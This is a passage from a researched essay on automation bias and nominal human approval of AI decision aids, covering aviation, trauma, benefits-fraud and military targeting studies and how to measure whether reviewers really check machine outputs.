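The experiments with wrong advice support the boundary in a different way, and the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. In a breakdown, the aid disappears and the operator has to do the task unaided. A pilot whose icing display goes blank knows that it has gone blank, and struggles because of what they failed to keep track of beforehand. With wrong advice, the aid carries on as usual. The pilot may be fully alert and still follow it, because nothing marks this recommendation as different from the last fifty. (Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine without enough checking, is mainly a problem of this second kind.)

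The meta-analysis treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situational awareness, not as poor performance after a failure, and this hides some of the most relevant evidence. Its table has no entry under either heading for Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, or Rovira and colleagues, although all three are among the six experiments and found that wrong recommendations were especially harmful. Sarter and Schroeder's study appears only as a perfect +1 for routine performance. The case for caution about recommendations is therefore stronger than the two breakdown experiments suggest, but it rests mostly on evidence about wrong advice.

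### A challenge from the nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. These four studies provide little support for the effect. For example, one with working air traffic controllers found no significant effect on any of the six measures.

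Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own evidence from nuclear simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, their 2018 presentation, reanalyses four older studies. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases in the data where operators had fallen out of the loop, but concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another, automating the operating procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance after failures. However, the participants in that study were mostly engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures.

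*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports the most important of the four studies, which used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situational awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Workload and performance after a failure didn't change significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

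In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the support system had never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system had failed to close. A computer that guides operators through a procedure might well help them deal with a stuck valve, and more guidance might help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to switch the guidance off or make it suggest the wrong step.

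Another objection in the reply concerns the measure of situational awareness. The crews judged how important various plant parameters were, which an experienced operator could do from general knowledge without knowing, for example, whether a particular valve was open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a real decline after failures. The operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties fit the lumberjack effect, as acknowledged in the 2018 presentation.

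The first objection seems decisive on method, because an experiment in which the aid works throughout can't show what happens when the aid fails. Jamieson and Skraaning still have a useful finding, since many real emergencies involve a faulty plant and a working aid, and more automation did no detectable harm under those conditions in their experiment. Their complaint about students also stands, and the reply concedes it. Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, which tested expert operators with three levels of automation in a complex simulation, did confirm some of the laboratory results from simpler tasks.

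Both sides could have made more use of Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning list it among the studies of complex work because it put commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator, but they reuse the meta-analysis's single entry for it, which covers routine performance. The comparison therefore omits the pilots' worse results when the commands were wrong, which are some of the best evidence that the problem extends beyond students.

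### Thirty-two pilots and a crowded airport

A more recent experiment compared several kinds of support in a realistic task. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots a tablet that helped them choose where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance. Eight pilots used each version:

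- The baseline version had no AI and became available only in an emergency.
- The recommendation version also appeared only in an emergency. It ranked the airports and recommended up to three, with yellow and red highlights for criteria that an airport barely met or failed.
- The continuous version was available throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems but never recommended an airport.
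- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It weighed so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to tell exactly why an airport ranked first, much as they would with a neural network.

Each pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of Hamburg airport, in that order. The third scenario tested whether pilots relied too much on the system. It recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and the usual alternative, but didn't account for traffic from other Hamburg flights that would also be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and they counted a pilot as relying too much on it if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

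| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation version differed significantly from the baseline (one-sided p = .02). The risk was six times as high, but with so few pilots the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to about 39. Zhang and colleagues compared each version with no AI, not with the other versions. Applying the same test to recommendations and continuous hints gives a p-value of about .30, so the difference between six pilots and four could easily be chance. The experiment is evidence that recommendations can make experts overlook something they would otherwise have considered, but it doesn't establish that recommendations are worse than hints.

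The hints could also mislead pilots. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots without highlights mentioned the wet runway only briefly or not at all. Several who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they knew the braking conditions were fine. One said that "red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and considered Hanover partly for that reason.

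Agreement with the machine was a poor sign of reliance on it. For the passenger with the heart attack, the system recommended Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The researchers had expected resistance because four pilots in an earlier focus group preferred to land in Faro or return to Tenerife. Without the eight pilots who had no AI, the others' choices would have looked like obedience to the system.

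Recommendations didn't clearly save more time than continuous hints. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with no AI, pilots with continuous hints were 99 seconds faster, and those with both were 119 seconds faster, but the differences among the three AI versions weren't significant. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this was only suggestive (p = .07). Pilots with both had often already chosen Casablanca as the place to go in an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation first had to work out whether it was good.

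Zhang and colleagues call these two patterns forward and backward reasoning. Pilots who reason forward start with the circumstances and arrive at an airport, while those who reason backward start with the recommended airport and look for objections. In the Hanover scenario, the two pilots in the recommendation group who thought about traffic had both set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. A factor missing from the table is hard to find by searching the table for objections.

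### Thirty-five trauma doctors and nurses

Recommendations had better results in a medical experiment. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) who treat serious injuries. For each of 12 simulated cases based on real children, participants decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. A recorded voice reported the injury, vital signs and examination findings over about a minute and a half. Participants could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the recording ended.

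Three cases had no AI. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked vital signs as normal or abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display also showed risk predictions and two recommendations after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
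|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the system's help. If people decide correctly 55% of the time without help, their odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.2. Multiplying by 1.80 gives 2.2, or a correct decision about 69% of the time. That is a substantial improvement for a system that was wrong in one case out of four, and the participants took no longer to decide.

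Only the second comparison was statistically significant. The third, which compared the two kinds of support directly, doesn't rule out that they were equally good, so we can't conclude that recommendations work and information doesn't. The 816 decisions show that the whole package helped, but not how much the recommendations added to it.

The timing of the answers raises further doubts about the recommendations' effect. In about half of the decisions, participants chose a first answer before hearing the examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions assigned a recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. After a correct recommendation, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times, and after an incorrect one they switched to a wrong answer twice.

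Some of the advantage seems to have arisen before any recommendation was given. Among final answers given while the voice was still speaking, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information alone, although the displays were the same up to that point. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the figure for cases with recommendations leaves out people who later corrected a wrong answer. The rest may be chance. Either way, the recommendations probably helped less than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

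Eighteen participants said they had taken the AI's recommendations into account, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found it useful when the advice "made me step back", even if the AI turned out to be wrong. A surgeon found disagreement with the AI "discomfiting". Hardly anyone worried about the information display, which one resident called "pretty objective", though another pointed out that it could emphasize the wrong finding.

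### Why timing matters

Much of the apparent conflict between the pilot and trauma-team results comes from the researchers measuring different things. The Hanover scenario tested a single recommendation that was bound to be bad, so it could measure only the harm from following the machine, which is *h* in the earlier test. Mastrianni and colleagues gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, and measured the overall result, which reflects the balance between *g* and *h*. Recommendations can mislead people badly when they are wrong and still improve decisions on average.

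Timing probably explains some of the rest. Pilots with the recommendation version opened the system after the emergency had begun, and a ranked list was the first thing they saw. Most of the trauma team had already formed a view when the advice arrived, so it served as a second opinion. The same was true for pilots with the combined version during the medical emergency, when they were both quick and well prepared. It is less clear that preparation helped them avoid Hanover. They had mostly planned for an urgent landing, which was no use when an airport closed and there was plenty of time. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the combined group reasoned any differently from the recommendation group in that scenario.

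Late advice also has a drawback, because people who have already decided are less likely to change their minds, whether the advice is right or wrong. Participants in the trauma study kept a correct answer after seeing an incorrect recommendation in 29 decisions, and kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation in 51 others. Designs that deliberately withhold advice until people have committed to an answer involve the same trade-off.

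Waiting isn't always possible in an emergency. A system that recommends early can stop a team from preparing blood for a child who doesn't need it, but it has to give that advice before all the findings are in. If it waits, its advice will be more accurate but have less effect. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts who got advice before making a first decision were faster under time pressure and not noticeably less accurate.

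Language models also make it possible to give people feedback on their own plans. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose investment funds to suit a particular investor. One tool recommended a set of funds with a short explanation for each. The other asked people to write down what they intended to buy and why, then commented on what they might have missed. People using the second tool built slightly better diversified portfolios, made fewer trades, and felt that more of the decision was their own. Those who received recommendations tended to blame the AI when they were unhappy with the outcome.

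Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best time to help is when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing it up. Participants were evenly split over which tool they preferred. Many found the recommendations easier to act on and a better source of ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

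## Why human approval can become a formality

The pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic had full authority to land elsewhere, and they made that choice once. A benefits official or a radiologist may make a similar choice hundreds of times a week, with a machine that is usually right. They can keep the power to refuse the machine's advice but almost never use it. Their sign-off then becomes nominal approval, meaning they lack the time, information or freedom to judge the case.

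### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as with the fires the camera detector missed. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a pilot obeys a command display based on a wrong estimate of where the ice is.

Reviewers see only the cases that the machine selects, so even a perfect review can reject wrong selections but cannot catch cases the machine missed.

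In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring an automated task less closely than it requires, and traced both to attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and shift their attention from the task the machine seems to be handling to the tasks nobody else will do. A skipped check usually has no bad consequence, which makes the next one easier to skip. People can also look at the right data and fail to notice that it contradicts the machine.

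Approving a machine's outputs with little checking is often reasonable from the operator's point of view. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and a proper check takes five minutes, the operator spends more than eight hours, on average, to find each error. Other work will nearly always seem more urgent.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. One likely reason is that people who practise with a reliable machine mostly see it get things right.

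*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
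|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how readers respond to supposed AI advice and can't be used to predict how often a real product would mislead them.

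### Advice from language models

Language models can argue for their answers, so a reviewer has more to check but may also be persuaded by the arguments. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems that invite a quick but wrong answer. Some people worked alone, while others could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

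People who had the assistant consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates their deference, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People answered 45.8% of the problems correctly without the assistant, compared with 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

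In another of the experiments, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

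Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, isolated the effect of feedback. Participants discussed five questions with a language model that was either consistently helpful or consistently unhelpful. When they received feedback after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust a model that was always wrong.

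The questions had two possible answers and were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about what guessing would give. Participants therefore had little knowledge to check the model against. A specialist would usually have more, but a reviewer who depends on the machine for information about the case might not. Many reviewers also get little feedback. An official who wrongly approves a fraud flag may hear about it only if the family appeals, perhaps years later and to a different office.

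AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect for hard questions about films, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A reviewer who can't judge a case should send it back, and approval becomes less informative if reviewers stop doing so.

Doctors are vulnerable too, even those trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate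 errors in three of the six cases. They scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of their cases came with flawed recommendations, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial of 72 doctors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, while the other also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 points higher. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the improvement depended partly on AI too.

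A reviewer might try to catch an AI's errors by checking its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

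In some cases, the physicians had the right answer before the AI showed them a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the AI's citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and the citations weren't randomly assigned. A physician whom the AI had already convinced may also have read its sources more generously. Still, reading the sources didn't protect the physicians from every wrong answer, and an apparently relevant citation may have made some of those answers more convincing.

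### Minutes per case

How closely people can check also depends on how much time they have. The average is easy to calculate:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes available per reviewer ÷ cases

Suppose a benefits office has six reviewers, each with 300 minutes a day for reviewing, and its software flags 1,200 claims a day. Each claim gets 6 × 300 ÷ 1,200 = 1.5 minutes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors in a 2024 trial took roughly nine minutes per written case, with or without a language model. If the claims needed the same attention, the office would need about 36 reviewers, or would have to send its six reviewers only about 200 claims a day.

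The calculation gives an upper limit on the average time per review. Meetings, interruptions and difficult files all reduce the time left for an ordinary claim. The calculation can show that a review is too short to be real, but not that a longer one is careful. It also applies to officers approving strikes and to people approving an AI agent's actions.

When an agency buys software to save staff time, careful review uses up the time it hoped to save. If the agency then cuts reviewers or processes more claims, reviewers have less time for each case, even though the written procedure stays the same.

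Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people more likely to follow an AI. When Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem, those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). But when the assistant wasn't available, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% with unlimited time. Reviewers in a hurry may therefore fail mainly because they can't work out a good answer of their own. The study used short puzzles, though, and a reviewer with a long file may not have time to read it.

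### The cost of refusing

More time helps little if the reviewer sees only the data the software used. Suppose the office's software flags a claim because someone entered the family's income incorrectly. A reviewer looking at the same record will think the flag makes sense. To find the error, the reviewer needs something the software didn't use, such as a payslip or a phone call to the family.

Many workplaces also make it harder to reject a system's recommendation than to accept it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania does this with a tool that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. There are good reasons for such a rule, since overrides can be careless or prejudiced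 and a record lets others examine them later. But if only overrides need an explanation, an uncertain reviewer has a reason to approve.

Justifying overrides can quickly use up the time for review. Suppose the benefits software is wrong in 5% of its 1,200 daily flags, and the reviewers catch every error. If each override takes 20 minutes to justify, the 60 overrides take 1,200 of the 1,800 minutes available. That leaves an average of 30 seconds to examine each claim, so the reviewers couldn't realistically catch every error. If they approved every flag, they would have 90 seconds per claim and no overrides to justify.

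### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model from April 2013 to July 2020 to estimate which applications for childcare benefits were likely to contain errors or fraud, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Officials then examined the applications with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) defines human-in-the-loop systems broadly enough to include this arrangement.

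Formally, a human decided whether a family had committed fraud. But the civil servant reviewing a flagged application received no information about why its score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). In one account in the AI Incident Database, officials "hastily marked those claims as fraudulent". An official in this position knows that something is supposed to be wrong but not what. Any small irregularity in the file can look like the explanation, and finding none doesn't show that the score was mistaken.

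The model alone also selected which families officials would investigate. The tax authority acknowledged that, at least from March 2016, low incomes raised the risk score and high incomes lowered it. Amnesty International found that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, while the AI Incident Database's account refers to parents with dual citizenship. Even a careful official would have struggled to notice such a pattern, because part of the evidence was in applications that officials never saw.

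Amnesty International also describes a discriminatory loop, in which the model kept reproducing the bias as it adapted with experience. A loop like this can form if a model learns from the results of investigations. Officials find fraud only where they look, and a hasty finding of fraud then counts as evidence that the model flagged the right case. Human review then fails to correct the model's errors and may reinforce them.

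The consequences for families included mental health problems and divorces. The model and the officials who reviewed its flags were only partly responsible. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) examines how parliament and the courts also failed to exercise proper control, both when the law was made and afterwards. The scandal is good evidence that compulsory human review can fail to protect people, but it is less clear how many of the false accusations came from the scores, because officials were also applying rules and policies set by others.

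### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

Green thinks policies requiring human oversight can make this kind of failure more likely. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and found three main approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

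Green argues that banning solely automated decisions, giving people discretion over an algorithm's output, and requiring meaningful oversight all fail to protect people reliably. An agency can get around a ban by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion often fails because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Policies that require meaningful oversight do not define it precisely, and most of what they recommend is either ineffective or hard to achieve. Explanations, for instance, can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong.

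Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise bad algorithms. If an algorithm is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone, the promise of a human check makes it seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing the problem or showing that the check works. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it just a "second opinion" when it was criticised. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, who hadn't chosen the system.

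One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required judges to use their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can only improve sentencing by changing some sentences. If the court doubted that COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to change sentences, Green thinks it should have kept the score out of sentencing.

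Green proposes that before agencies can use an algorithm, they should have to justify it publicly and provide evidence that any human oversight works. An agency that couldn't do this wouldn't be allowed to rely on a human reviewer instead.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Green acknowledges an evaluation of the Allegheny County tool in which staff overrode many errors. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. The conditions were favorable, since each physician saw only 16 questions and had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

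Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to check a machine that agencies adopt because it predicts better than they do. This is a serious difficulty, but a less accurate reviewer can still catch some of the machine's mistakes if the two make different ones. A caseworker who has visited a family may know something that the model doesn't. (Whether such overrides improve results overall depends on how many correct outputs the reviewer also rejects.)

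The argument about legitimacy holds even if reviewers sometimes catch errors. It requires only that policies give agencies credit for having a reviewer, regardless of how many errors that reviewer catches. For example, the Dutch tax authority could truthfully say that a civil servant reviewed every flagged application.

### What an override rate can and can't show

Agencies sometimes offer overrides as evidence that their staff are really deciding. Regulators have made a related inference. Green cites European and British guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. But an override rate combines the behaviour of the machine with that of the reviewer:

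override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Very different values can give the same rate. Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 cases in which the right decision is either to approve or to refuse, and each overrides the machine 100 times:

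| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Correct outputs they wrongly reject | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 1,900 | 200 |

Office A has an excellent machine and careful reviewers, while Office B has a poor machine and reviewers who miss 95% of its errors. Office C would do better if its reviewers stopped intervening. A higher override rate wouldn't necessarily be better. Judges in several parts of the United States often override recommendations to release defendants, and Green cites evidence that this has increased detention and racial disparities. If an agency set a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

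To tell these offices apart, someone needs to find out what the right decisions were. One way is to give a random sample of approved cases to experienced people who have more time and better information, and who can't see the machine's output. In a sample of 200 approvals, they would expect to find about 38 errors in Office B and none in Office A. Rechecking some overrides as well would expose Office C. The sample has to include cases that the machine didn't flag, or it will miss the errors of omission.

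Another way is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures *c* directly, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that someone removes them before they affect anybody. A few successes aren't enough, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of such errors in the long run, at the 95% confidence level.

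Chanda and colleagues used a more detailed method, which requires reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. It measures how often reviewers switched to the machine's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Someone who always defers to the machine scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they weren't simply deferring, but they were far from perfect on either measure. Because reviewers have to do each case themselves first, the method may be practical only for a sample of cases.

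Activity logs are a cheaper way to look for careless review than testing reviewers on cases with known answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded what people did while completing tasks with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the study had 77 participants. Those who relied too much on the model tended to skim the task and copy whole paragraphs, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully. Some people hesitated over misinformation and still accepted it, so a pause before approval doesn't prove that a reviewer has resolved a doubt. An agency can use logs to choose whose work to recheck, but it still needs cases with known answers to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

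## Military targeting: AI support in practice

In targeting, armed forces mostly use AI to support decisions rather than make them. Software finds possible targets, ranks them and proposes ways to attack them, and an officer approves or rejects each proposal. The officer's approval can become a formality for the same reasons a benefits official's can, but a strike, unlike a benefits decision, can't be reversed on appeal.

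### From sensor data to strike

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional target through a series of real technologies. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, says advanced militaries already use these technologies, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In the story, an army watches a town in a neighbouring country from which enemy forces have launched attacks.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
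|---|---|---|
| Watching the area | Scans satellite images and flags twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre | Treat the sites as potential targets |
| Surveillance | Reports that a phone has entered the centre, then intercepts and translates a text containing "launching soon" | An analyst who can't read the dialect relies on the translation, because no translator is available |
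| Identification | Matches the phone to a man called Christo and gives him a risk score of 7 out of 10, enough to classify him as an enemy fighter | The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score, and confirms it |
| Sign-off | Writes an intelligence report | Commanders quickly approve it and send a drone |
| Last look | Labels objects in the drone's video as crates, and four people as men of military age | The analyst concludes that the crates are probably linked to recent attacks, and commanders receive an urgent recommendation to strike |

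A person acts at every step, but almost everything they know about Christo comes from software. The analyst has three minutes to review four social media posts, Christo's online contacts, six phone calls and camera footage of three trips near an enemy base. That isn't long enough to check the translations, so the analyst skips part of the evidence and accepts the score.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. Suppose the translation, the phone match, the risk score and the two video labels are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five will then be right in only 59% of cases. A risk score for every resident also has the same problem with rare events as the fire cameras. If 1% of residents were fighters and the score had the same error rates as the fire detector, about 85% of the people it flagged would be civilians.

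Some systems merge several of these steps into one output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written by Arthur Holland Michel with observations from the ICRC, warns that this can leave the user to judge only whether to trust the system. It contrasts software that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with software that reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The ICRC urges particular caution about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. This fits the icing experiment, in which wrong commands misled pilots more than wrong descriptions did.

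### The Maven Smart System

The main US system for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does now:

- It fuses radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
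- It lists targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranks them by strategic importance.
- It identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack a target, and proposes a direction of attack and the munitions to use.
- After a strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

Maven therefore covers the first three stages of automation and leaves the fourth, the attack itself, to military units. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" and that commanders could choose a target and a way to strike it by clicking on a screen. This is somewhere between levels 3 and 5 on the ten-level scale, depending on how many options the screen offers and whether a click sends the order.

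Accounts differ on how much the language models inside Maven do. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents and are far from able to make targeting decisions. Klare says commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate and rank target lists. The difference matters because ranking targets helps select an action. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and was turning to other companies, including OpenAI.

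According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are too old to describe the current system, and they measure only one of its functions.

### Patriot

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, people were supervising the system's classifications when it classified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

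The Patriot missile system automates much of the decision to fire because ballistic missiles arrive so fast. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how automation changed the crew's job. Gun crews had looked and listened for aircraft and fired at whatever threatened them. From the 1970s, a separate command system recommended which unit should engage which threat. Patriot, which entered service in the early 1980s, built this logic into the weapon. In its automatic mode, the system conducts the engagement while operators monitor it.

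The automatic mode successfully engaged Iraqi missiles in both Gulf wars. Hawley and colleagues say there were also an "unacceptable number" of friendly-fire engagements, particularly in 2003, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. They warn of the familiar loss of situational awareness, and also that the Army did not understand well what a supervisor's job involved or how to train people for it.

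The crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct sensor data. In the Patriot case, the system's classification was wrong, so even an operator who read the screen perfectly would have seen a missile. To stop the launch, the operator needed a reason to doubt the classification, such as a flight plan or a radio call, and enough time to act on it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two systems to help produce targets in Gaza, Lavender for people and the Gospel for buildings and other structures. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classifies both as decision support, because humans ultimately make the decisions.

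In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. His report was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, even though the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

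The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to independently check whether each target met the legal requirements.

If the officers' figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and checking that they were men would have caught few of the errors. In that case, the software would have chosen the targets and the officers would have approved them in name only. If the military's account is accurate, analysts chose the targets and Lavender supplied some of the evidence. The label "decision support" doesn't show which account is right, and both depend on the word of people inside the military.

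### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Georgia Tech.

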